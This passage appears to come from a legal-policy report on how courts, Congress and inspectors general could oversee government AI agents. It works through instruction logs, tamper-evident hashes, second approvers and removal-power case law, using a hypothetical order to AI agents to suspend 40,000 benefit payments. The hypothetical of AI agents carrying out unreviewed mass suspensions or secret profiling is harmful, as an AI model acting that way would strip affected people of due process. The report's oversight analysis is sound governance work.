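Judges presume that public officials have done their jobs properly, and therefore that an agency has handed over the complete record. A challenger needs clear evidence to overcome this presumption. The presumption is reasonable in most cases, and it spares judges from searching every agency's email. But it worked badly in the NEH case, where McMahon later concluded that she had been falsely assured that the 27 documents were the complete record.

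An agency can also admit that documents exist and withhold them. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government listed about 400 withheld or redacted items, of which 96 remained in dispute. McMahon (2026) rejected every claim of privilege on 5 February 2026. The government had argued that 36 of the disputed communications were confidential, even though no lawyer took part in them, because officials at several agencies shared the legal aim of cancelling grants lawfully. McMahon replied that this argument would make virtually all coordination between agencies secret. By the same reasoning, an agency head's legal questions to a chatbot probably wouldn't be privileged, unless perhaps a lawyer had told the agency head to ask them.

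The deliberative process privilege is a bigger obstacle. It protects advice and discussion that come before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. A judge can override it when the need for the evidence is strong enough. But the federal appeals court in Washington has held that deliberative documents normally aren't part of the administrative record, so an agency sued there may not have to list them. With the benefits order, this could hide the agency head's earlier questions but, as with a FOIA request, shouldn't hide the order itself.

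The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence about national security systems. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. If the judge accepts that disclosure could reasonably endanger national security, the evidence stays out however badly the plaintiff needs it, and sometimes the case ends. A tamper-evident log would make it easier to ask a judge to review a single entry in private, but the judge wouldn't have to release it.

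### No plaintiff, or relief that comes too late

Some abuses never reach a judge because nobody can prove they were a victim. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance under Section 702, because they couldn't show that the government had collected their messages. If an official used AI agents to build secret profiles of critics, the critics would have the same problem proving they had been profiled.

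Courts also don't review decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), these decisions have usually included choices not to enforce a law. If an AI system dropped every investigation of the president's donors, that would therefore be hard to challenge under the APA. Constitutional claims usually remain open, as the NEH case shows. The benefits order is easier to review, because a statute defines who is entitled to the payments and a judge can compare the agency's decision with it.

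Winning a lawsuit doesn't always bring the money back quickly. Under the APA, a judge can order an agency to do what a statute requires, including paying benefits it owes, but can't award damages for the consequences. Claims over $10,000 based on a contract with the government generally go to a separate court. McMahon therefore stopped NEH from spending the grant money elsewhere but didn't order it to pay the grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her final ruling made the government rescind the termination letters but again didn't require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. By then, most of the named plaintiffs' grant periods had ended.

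Since June 2025, it has also been harder for one judge to protect everyone affected by a government action. In *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It did not rule out class actions, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, and it left open whether a judge can set aside an agency's decision for the whole country under the APA. Four weeks later, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) protected a proposed class of grant holders because the government had treated them all the same way. Class actions make evidence of a single instruction much more valuable, because without it the government can describe 40,000 suspensions as separate decisions.

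### Caputo's "fourth settlement"

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, wants to make the documentation of AI systems part of the administrative record. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) starts from a dilemma that he dates to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. Governments need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but courts, Congress and the public can't easily follow what the experts do. He argues that American law has settled this tension three times, mostly by reviewing procedure instead of substance. The procedures have accumulated, and a recent change to one number in an air-quality standard took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

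Caputo thinks AI could help overseers question records like these directly, so that agencies could stay expert without becoming incomprehensible. In return, an agency that relied on AI to make rules or decide cases would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier". It would cover:

- what the system decides, and whether a person reviews its outputs and ever overrules them
- the data behind it, its measured accuracy for different groups, and tests of how it fails
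- plans for monitoring it, a log of changes, and what anyone can reconstruct about individual decisions
- who is responsible for it, and what the vendor refuses to disclose

The requirements would be more demanding for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits than for one that sorts mail. If an update significantly changed the results, the reasoning or the effect on particular groups, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the likely effects. *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) is one obstacle, because it bars courts from requiring public comment on changes to interpretive rules when the APA doesn't. Caputo replies that changing a model amends the rule itself if the change alters the standard the agency actually applies.

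Courts would then practice "deference to audit". A judge would ask whether the agency had tested and documented the system and obtained independent verification, instead of evaluating the algorithm herself or accepting the system's account of its own reasoning. If the agency had done so, she would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, though challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Vendors that claimed trade secrets would disclose them confidentially to the court and, where appropriate, to the challengers' experts.

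This is a sensible plan for a system that makes the same kind of decision every day. But the dossier, like OMB's rules, describes the system without recording what someone told it to do on a particular occasion. Even if ChatGPT had passed every reasonable audit, Fox could still have asked it a vague question and treated the answers as findings. A judge would need both the dossier and the log entry.

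Caputo does offer one test that would help with the benefits order, which is to check whether human reviewers approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could read them. If the agency head claimed to have chosen the 40,000 people herself, the log's timestamps would disprove this, since nobody could review that many files in one evening.

### Would judges end up running agencies?

One objection is that this asks too much of judges. They would have to settle disputes between experts over model versions and error rates, and plaintiffs would demand logs in every benefits case. Judges might also end up supervising agencies for years. The Idaho settlement left the state to develop a new formula while the case stayed open. Caputo himself would let courts order outside audits or changes to purchasing when an agency's failures are systematic, which comes close to managing the agency.

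Caputo answers that an agency can reuse one audit of a system across many decisions, so oversight work should grow more slowly than the number of cases. He also thinks judges should often send a faulty decision back without cancelling everything the system decided, because cancelling it all could leave millions of people waiting for new decisions. Judges already refuse some requests that would have them run agencies. McMahon, for example, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about closed programs and staff cuts at NEH and kept only those about cancelled grants.

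Missing records also make work for judges. The NEH plaintiffs needed months of motions, four depositions and a ruling on 96 documents to establish what a single saved spreadsheet could have shown at the start. Law360's *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reported Judge McMahon's complaint that a "piddling" dispute over privilege was slowing the case. An instruction log would have let her read Fox's prompt in the first week.

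Judges can't require the dossier or the log on their own, because the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law requires. Congress would have to mandate these records, or agencies would have to adopt them voluntarily.

### The benefits order before a judge

Suppose the agency head gives her order without needing a second approver, and a court clerk's office is one of the outside witnesses to the log.

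| Time | If nobody preserved the instruction | If the log is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 9:04 p.m. | The agents start work and the platform saves nothing | The system saves the order, and the witnesses sign the hash that covers it |
| Friday, 6 a.m. | 40,000 payments don't arrive | The same |
| Friday, noon | Legal aid lawyers have heard from dozens of people and don't know whether the cases are connected | The same |
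| Friday, 5 p.m. | The lawyers sue for twelve clients and a proposed class, and ask for an emergency order | The same, and they ask for the log entry |
| Saturday, 10 a.m. | The government's lawyer tells the judge that staff stopped the payments after a fraud review | The judge orders the agency to produce the entry by noon |
| Saturday, evening | The judge restores the twelve clients' payments and asks for documents | The judge sees one order, 40,000 names and no notices, and restores payments to the whole class |
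| The next months | The two sides argue about whether the record is complete | The two sides argue about whether the match was lawful |

The claimants would have a strong case with or without the log. They know they got no notice, which due process and the 1988 matching law generally require, and they can prove that without a log. A bold judge might protect the whole class on Saturday without one, especially if news reports showed how many people had lost their payments. With the log, she wouldn't have to guess whether the cases share a cause, and the government's lawyer couldn't describe an AI match as a staff review without risking a finding that he had misled the court.

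Even with the log, the judge couldn't act before Friday evening, because federal courts can't start a case themselves. An automatic alert to the clerk at 9:05 on Thursday wouldn't have let the judge act any sooner. The restored payments would probably reach banks on Monday or Tuesday, too late for some people's rent. A court has time to prevent the harm only if a rule keeps payments going until claimants have had notice or someone else approves the suspension.

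The log would also help the judge check compliance the following week. The Lawfare scholars ask whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically. More simply, the judge could require a log entry for each restored payment and have a court-appointed expert check the 40,000 entries against her order, instead of relying on an official's sworn statement that the agency had complied.

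## Can Congress and inspectors general see AI activity records?

Congress and inspectors general can ask what an official told a government AI system without waiting for a lawsuit. They have broad legal rights to agency records, but in practice they rely on officials to hand the records over, and forcing a reluctant official to do so can take years.

### Committee subpoenas

The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel people to provide information it needs to write laws. The House lets its committees issue subpoenas, and most committees let the chair, who belongs to the majority party, decide when to issue them. The ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, can normally only request information, not compel it.

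An old statute gives the minority party slightly more access. Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, can request information from an executive agency, and the agency is supposed to provide it. It is unclear whether the members can enforce these requests. A federal appeals court let a group of members sue in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. The statute would cover the agency in the benefits order, but probably not the president's own office.

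A congressional subpoena needs a legislative purpose, though judges rarely question a committee's motives. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group said a Senate subcommittee was using a subpoena to harass it. The Supreme Court held that the senators could not be sued because issuing the subpoena was part of their legislative work.

If an official ignores a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold him in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The department has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold material because the president has claimed executive privilege. The House can also sue, as it did after subpoenaing Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021 after a settlement. If a subpoena issued in February 2027 took as long to resolve, the House would get a response in March 2029, after President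 Trump's term ends. The term of the House that issued it would also have ended, so the next House would have to take over the case.

Congress can use its control of spending to put more pressure on officials. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* notes that Democrats could withhold money from the administration's priorities until officials testify or comply with other requests.

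### The president's papers

The Supreme Court set special limits on subpoenas for a president's personal papers in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020). House committees had asked Trump's accountants and two banks for his financial records. The Court rejected both the House's view that any legislative purpose was enough and Trump's view that Congress had to show the kind of need that overcomes executive privilege. It told judges to consider:

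1. whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere
2. whether the subpoena asks for more than Congress needs
3. how well Congress has shown that the information would help it legislate
4. how much the subpoena would burden the president

The Court added that Congress can't use a president's finances as a "case study" for general legislation. In September 2022, more than three years after the first subpoena, the accountants agreed to hand over documents.

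These limits would matter if a president discussed private business with a chatbot. For official conversations, the White House would more likely claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice to the president but isn't absolute. Congress should have an easier time getting an agency head's instruction to suspend payments, which is neither a president's personal paper nor advice to him, unless the order came from the White House.

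### The letter about Grok

In October 2026, TIME reported that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, during a December 2025 Oval Office meeting with Musk. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok said that many would probably celebrate. American forces captured Maduro weeks later, though nobody has shown that the chatbot influenced the decision.

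Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members of the Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October. They argued that any prompts he or his staff had typed for official purposes, and the answers, belonged to the United States and that the law required the White House to preserve them (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

House Democrats also wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they asked how the White House logs and audits chatbot use, whether vendors can keep or read the conversations, and whether staff may enter classified information. They also asked about past security incidents and failures to preserve records. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* adds that they requested a description of Trump's own use, including in front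 of outsiders such as Musk. These were sensible questions, and the answers would have shown whether there were any logs to subpoena.

Raskin and Garcia could not compel an answer because their party was in the minority. The only known reply came from a White House official, who told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). That assurance covers little if the administration is relying on the Justice Department's reading of the law, since the department considers the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. No public account of a briefing seems to have appeared by the start of December.

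Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) reports that White House Counsel Will Scharf explained the administration's general position in November. He told Democratic ranking members that their demands were not committee requests because they didn't yet chair the committees. President Biden's lawyers told Republicans much the same after the 2022 elections, according to CNN's *White House tells GOP chairmen they'll have to restart oversight requests* (2022). Both administrations were probably right about the law.

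The November 2026 elections left Democrats with at least 258 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to WSOC-TV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. Raskin and Garcia are likely to become committee chairs when Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They could then subpoena the White House or the company that runs Grok for answers to their questions.

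### The order to contractors

Trump has made it harder for Congress to get information from federal contractors. On 20 November he signed Executive Order 14438, which requires them to tell the White House immediately about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must withhold anything the White House or their agency decides is privileged, and agencies are to consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey.

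The order matters for AI because vendors may hold the only copy of an official's conversation outside the government. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* concludes that the order appears to cover records in the contractor's own files. The Justice Department had also argued in August that executive privilege can extend to a president's communications with "private advisers", which might describe Musk.

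Raskin dismissed the order as having "all the force of an inter-office memo", according to The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026). He has a point, since a president can't cancel a committee's subpoena. But a company that depends on federal contracts may wait for permission, and the order sets no deadline for the White House to grant it. Three law firms quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* warn that companies could face penalties from either side.

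Lawmakers are already asking vendors about government surveillance. Five days after the order, Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other House Democrats questioned 12 Homeland Security contractors, including Palantir and Clearview AI, about their contracts and handling of data, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The companies' responses may be an early sign of the order's effect.

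### The Government Accountability Office

The GAO has a statutory right to agency records, and the president can't fire its head, the Comptroller General. Most of its work comes from Congress, and its policy gives requests from ranking members the same priority as requests from chairs, so a minority party can use the GAO without subpoena power.

If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, can send a formal demand, wait 20 days, report the refusal to Congress, wait another 20 days and then sue. He can't sue over activities that the president classes as foreign intelligence, and the White House can block suits over some internal deliberations. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed the Comptroller General's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that he lacked standing. Congress confirmed the GAO's power to sue in 2017, though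 courts might still find that it lacks standing.

The GAO's audits of federal AI have mostly found that agencies don't keep complete records of the AI they use. In 2021 it reported that 13 of 14 law enforcement agencies using outside facial recognition systems weren't tracking which ones their employees used. In December 2023 it counted about 1,200 current and planned AI uses at 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15. In July 2025 it reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in one year.

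### Inspectors general

An inspector general can demand any record available to the agency, which should include its AI logs. In 2015 the Justice Department claimed it could withhold some material, such as wiretap records, but Congress passed a law the next year that rejected most of that claim. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from contractors. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious abuse to the agency head, the agency head has seven days to send the report to Congress.

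The White House Office has no inspector general. In several departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, the secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on certain grounds, such as national security, but must tell Congress.

On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals broke the law, but she didn't reinstate them because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. The rule therefore gives an inspector general about a month, which is enough time to copy and read one log entry if the inspector general already knows which entry to look for.

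Later events give mixed evidence about the independence of inspectors general. In February 2025, Trump fired the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID a day after the inspector general's office published a critical report. He nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general. In June 2026, the House passed an anti-fraud bill that many Democrats opposed, partly because they feared it would increase political influence over inspectors general, according to Newhouse (2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

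But some offices kept publishing unwelcome findings. In December 2025, the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Secretary Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive details of a planned strike over the messaging app Signal. Hegseth declined an interview. The app had deleted many of the messages, so the investigators relied partly on the copy The Atlantic had published. An official who used a private chatbot could cause the same problem, and no journalist would be in the conversation to save a copy.

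Inspectors general have also found gaps in how agencies manage AI. The Homeland Security inspector general made 20 recommendations in January 2025 and found that the department had no reliable process for checking its list of AI uses. A year later, the Veterans Affairs inspector general found that the health service had no formal way to track or resolve the risks to patients from AI chat tools. These audits covered management, and none seems to have sampled the instructions officials gave an AI system, which an auditor would need to do to find the benefits order.

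### Intelligence activities and whistleblowers

Congress receives some secret information without having to ask for it. The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and must promptly report illegal ones. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can limit notice to eight leaders, four from each party.

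Unlike a subpoena issued by a committee chair, this arrangement includes the minority party. But leaders who are briefed in secret may be unable to act on what they learn. In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of a warrantless surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not fully evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator who received a log of secret AI instructions under the same conditions would face much the same problem.

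Whistleblowers can tell Congress which records to ask for. The law protects most federal employees who disclose wrongdoing, and contractor employees have some protection when they speak to members of Congress. Mayer Brown notes that Trump's order to contractors doesn't mention that protection.

Intelligence employees have a narrower path to Congress, through an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether a complaint is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019, an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The acting intelligence director withheld the complaint on the Justice Department's advice, and the committees received it after about six weeks instead of three. The committees knew to demand it only because Inspector General Michael Atkinson told them it existed. Trump dismissed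 Atkinson the following April. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress, which would remove the step where an agency head can hold up a complaint.

Using AI agents to carry out an official's orders could leave fewer potential whistleblowers, because caseworkers and lawyers would no longer see those orders. Whistleblowing would then depend more on the IT staff who run the systems. In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, an IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board, told Congress that DOGE staff had demanded powerful accounts and had asked that nobody log their activity. The agency denied giving DOGE access. Any logging law could easily include protection for administrators who report requests to turn off AI logs.

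### Standing access and automatic alerts

Congress could avoid some of the delay by giving overseers access before a dispute starts. The GAO and an agency's inspector general could have permanent access to the agency's instruction log, while committees could receive automatic alerts about high-stakes entries and request the text when they needed it. An agency head who wanted to obstruct oversight would then have to cut off access openly instead of answering requests slowly.

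Sharing these records risks leaks. The log entry for the benefits order would contain tax information, which federal law lets the tax committees obtain on request but other committees only with special authorization. The GAO and the tax agency's inspector general can see more, so they are better suited to read full entries. Committees could usually work from a version without names.

Committees also use information for politics. The House Ways and Means Committee asked for Trump's tax returns in April 2019, received them in November 2022 and voted along party lines the next month to publish them. Presidents of both parties call such inquiries harassment, as Biden's White House did, according to CNN's *White House tees up a fight with GOP* (2023). A committee whose chair belongs to the president's party may instead ignore a serious alert. Sending each alert to both the chair and the ranking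 member would make that less likely but increase the risk of leaks.

Overseers also need the expertise to understand the records. Forethought suggests technical fellowships, training, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a group of experts that Congress closed in 1995. Congress would have to pay for this every year. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, though Congress didn't adopt the cut. Forethought also proposes expanding the GAO's audits of AI in national security, but the agencies with the most sensitive systems could keep refusing to cooperate unless the law changes what the GAO can sue over.

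The bills of 2026 so far do little to give Congress and inspectors general access to AI activity records. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would have the GAO evaluate how well agencies are adopting AI and identify laws that burden it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This would mainly be a check on slow adoption. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (November 2026) reported that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for federal AI agents. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

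### Who would have learned of the benefits order?

Members of Congress would hear about the benefits order almost as soon as the claimants did. If the 40,000 claimants were spread evenly, each House district would have about 92, and people who lose a federal payment often call their representative. Staff in several offices might notice the pattern by Friday afternoon, but they wouldn't know the cause.

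| Overseer | First sign of the order | When it could read the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Individual members | Friday, from constituents | Only if the agency or a colleague shares it |
| Agency's inspector general | Friday or Monday, from complaints or staff | Within days, if the agency saved it and cooperates |
| Committee chair | Friday, from other members | Within weeks, or years if the agency fights the subpoena |
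| GAO | When Congress asks for an audit | Within months, or much longer if the agency refuses |
| Intelligence committees | From the news | No special right, because this isn't an intelligence activity |

An automatic alert would have reached the inspector general and the committees at 9:05 on Thursday evening, nine hours before the payments were due. None of them could cancel the order, but the inspector general could call the agency's lawyers, and a committee chair could call the agency head or make the order public. Legal aid groups could then prepare a lawsuit overnight, though they would struggle to find clients who knew they were on the list.

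The alert would do much more if a statute also made the payment system wait, as the 1988 matching law makes agencies wait 30 days after Congress receives a matching agreement. Even two working days would let the inspector general read the order and see that nobody had verified the matches. In a real fraud, thieves could empty the accounts during that wait, so the agency would need the 24-hour emergency hold and then a prompt decision from the approvers.

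## Which of these safeguards may Congress impose on a president?

Congress can impose most of these safeguards on an agency head, because it created her agency and wrote the laws she administers. A president also has powers that come directly from the Constitution, and a statute can't take those away. If the president himself wanted the 40,000 payments stopped, his lawyers might argue that a law requiring a log, a second approver or a judge's consent can't bind him. Courts would test that claim against a handful of older cases.

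### Truman's steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute allowed this, and Congress had rejected a proposal to authorize such seizures five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Later courts have mostly relied on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

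1. The president acts with Congress's authorization. His power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied him authority. The outcome is uncertain and depends on circumstances.
3. He acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any power Congress has over the subject.

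In the third category, the president wins only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter, which is rare. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court held that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognize, so he could ignore a law about how passports describe Jerusalem.

Nothing similar applies to the benefits order. A statute created the payments, Congress appropriated the money, and the tax agency collected its records under another statute. If Congress forbade the match, a president who ordered it anyway would almost certainly lose. His better argument is that Congress can't choose which of his subordinates makes the final decision, and whether that argument succeeds depends on whom he can dismiss.

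### Whom the president can dismiss

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that Congress couldn't require the president to get the Senate's consent before firing a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it held that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal without cause, because the Court saw them as aides to Congress and the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

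Congress's power to protect officials from removal peaked with *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The Supreme Court upheld a law under which the attorney general could remove an independent counsel investigating senior officials only for good cause. It decided that this protection didn't keep the president from doing his constitutional job. The Court later changed direction, holding in *Seila Law* (2020) that Congress couldn't protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal at will.

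On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's six-to-three ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended protection from removal for members of commissions like the FTC. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

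Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to use it and must be able to dismiss them if he is to answer for what they do. He relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 wrote its laws on the new departments on the assumption that the president already had this power. He added that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court now considers executive work. He wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court overruled it.

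Justice Sonia Sotomayor makes the best argument for Congress in her dissent. The Constitution doesn't say how presidents may dismiss officers, and for over a century Congress and more than a dozen presidents had agreed on commissions with some independence. A president could still fire a commissioner for misconduct and influence the agency through its budget. She accused the majority of treating the president's duty to carry out the laws as permission to defy them. Roberts replied that officers whom a president can't dismiss tend to become more obedient to Congress rather than less political.

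Jackson's opinion in the steel case, *Youngstown*, cited *Humphrey's Executor* as its only example of a president losing in the third category. The category survives without that example, and Roberts himself cited *Youngstown* as proof that a president "is not all powerful".

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can protect Federal Reserve officials or the judges of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court from being fired. In a separate ruling the same day, it found that the administration hadn't let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when Trump fired her for cause, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court also did not decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking staff. A federal appeals court was due in the fall to consider Trump's effort to fire two immigration judges,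 according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026).

### Ranking the safeguards

No court seems to have ruled on any of these safeguards as applied to government AI. This ranking, from strongest to weakest, is therefore an estimate from the older cases:

| Safeguard | Domestic agencies | Military operations abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep and disclose records | Very strong for agencies, disputed for the White House | Strong for keeping records, weaker for disclosing them at once |
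| Limit on what money may buy | Very strong | Strong for equipment, disputed for tactics |
| Approver the president can dismiss | Strong | Disputed |
| Judge who approves in advance | Strong if the order affects particular people's rights | Weak |
| Approver the president can't dismiss | Very weak, except perhaps for junior staff | Very weak |
| Committee with a veto | None | None |

### Records and money

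The main case on records is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After resigning, Richard Nixon made an agreement that would have let him have his White House tapes destroyed. Congress passed a law that put the tapes and about 42 million pages of documents in government custody. Nixon argued that the law violated the separation of powers.

The Court applied a balancing test, first asking how far the law kept the executive branch from doing its constitutional work. If the law risked disrupting that work, the Court would ask whether an overriding need to pursue goals within Congress's authority justified the disruption. Nixon lost 7–2, partly because the papers stayed with executive officials and only a few archivists would screen them.

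A log of instructions to a benefits agency's AI should pass this test easily. It stays in the agency, delays nothing and affects an official Congress could regulate anyway. A log of the president's own conversations is a harder case. His lawyers can argue that the 1974 law dealt with one former president's papers after a scandal, while a permanent rule binds every president in office. Congress can reply that a sealed log interferes with a president's work even less than archivists reading the former president's papers did. Letting Congress read the log immediately would be much easier to attack.

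Congress can also limit the president through spending, because the Constitution forbids anyone to take money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. It can therefore refuse to pay for AI agents that suspend benefits without a second approval. But it can't use this power to do something the Constitution forbids. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named employees accused of subversion, because the law punished them without a trial. For similar reasons, Congress probably couldn't stop paying the White House staff until the president accepted an approver he can't dismiss.

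### Approvers inside the executive branch

*Slaughter* helps the case for an approver the president can dismiss. If at-will dismissal keeps an officer subordinate, then a rule requiring an official from another agency to sign the benefits order leaves the president in charge of both officials. The first Congress also set a precedent by creating a commission to buy back government debt, whose members were mostly cabinet secretaries but included the vice president and the chief justice. Roberts accepted the commission because, in his view, the president could have removed any member from it.

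The president's lawyers could go further and argue that he doesn't need any subordinate's consent. Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning against making the executive depend on "the control and co-operation of others". But Congress has always assigned decisions to particular officers, and the Court protected the president's power to dismiss them, which he wouldn't need if he could sign in their place. In *Myers*, the Court suggested that a president might be unable to overrule an officer to whom Congress had specifically given a decision, although he could fire the officer afterwards. After *Slaughter*, his lawyers would probably dispute that suggestion.

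Dismissal can take less than a day. On 20 October 1973, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox that evening. The refusals didn't save Cox's job, but the outcry they caused forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. An approver whom the president can dismiss might have a similar effect by refusing the benefits order, provided the public found out.

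Congress could make firing an approver less useful to a president by requiring Senate confirmation for the post and barring temporary replacements from signing orders. The president could still fire the approver, but no one could then approve the order until the Senate confirmed a successor. The vacancy would also block lawful orders, so the statute would need a short emergency hold.

Congress can no longer protect a senior approver from removal at will if the approver exercises executive power, and stopping payments is clearly an exercise of that power. It might still be able to protect a junior one, since *Slaughter* did not overrule *Morrison*. But Roberts wrote that everyone under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, which sounds broad enough to include junior staff.

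Ordinary civil service rules offer some protection, but presidents can narrow it. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurring opinion that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands of additional jobs into a category without that protection. The category covers policy-related posts and might well include an official who can block a mass suspension.

A dismissed approver who alleged retaliation would normally go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The president may now be able to fire the board's members too, and National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* warns that he could replace them with loyalists. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the board's status since *Slaughter*, but the dissent in that case lists it among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

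### A judge or a committee

Judges keep their posts for life, so *Slaughter* doesn't affect them. But federal judges can decide only real legal disputes, and Congress can't make them general supervisors of the executive branch. Warrants have long been accepted. For the benefits order, it would be legally safer for Congress to require the agency to file a case against the people on the list, with a lawyer to represent those it couldn't notify. A judge would then decide whether the government may stop particular people's benefits, which is ordinary judicial work.

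Congress couldn't get the same result by putting a staff of approvers in the judicial branch. In *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power*, Eddington (2026) makes this point about a 2025 bill to move the U.S. Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, to the judiciary. Because the marshals enforce the law, they have to answer to the president, and any change to the bill that fixed this problem would restore the presidential control it was meant to remove.

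Presidents have also resisted judicial approval in intelligence cases. After the press revealed in 2005 that President George W. Bush had authorized surveillance without going to the surveillance court, his Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly allowed it. The department added that if the surveillance statute forbade it, the statute would be unconstitutional as applied. The Supreme Court never decided the question. A president could make the same constitutional argument against requiring a judge's approval for AI surveillance of foreign agents, but it would be a poor argument against requiring approval to stop pensions.

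Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't give a committee a veto over executive actions such as the benefits order. The attorney general had let Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, stay in the country. A statute allowed either house of Congress to reverse such decisions, and the House of Representatives did. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president. The ruling undermined nearly 300 similar provisions. Congress can still require the agency to report the order and wait, which gives Congress time to pass a law without giving a committee the power to decide.

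*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) sets a similar limit on the Government Accountability Office. The Court held that the head of the GAO couldn't order budget cuts, because Congress can remove him and so can't give him executive power. The GAO can safely store the hashes of an instruction log and report any tampering. If payments required the GAO's signature, however, the agency making them could argue that an arm of Congress was controlling an executive decision. Requiring a court clerk's signature instead would carry less legal risk.

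### Military operations

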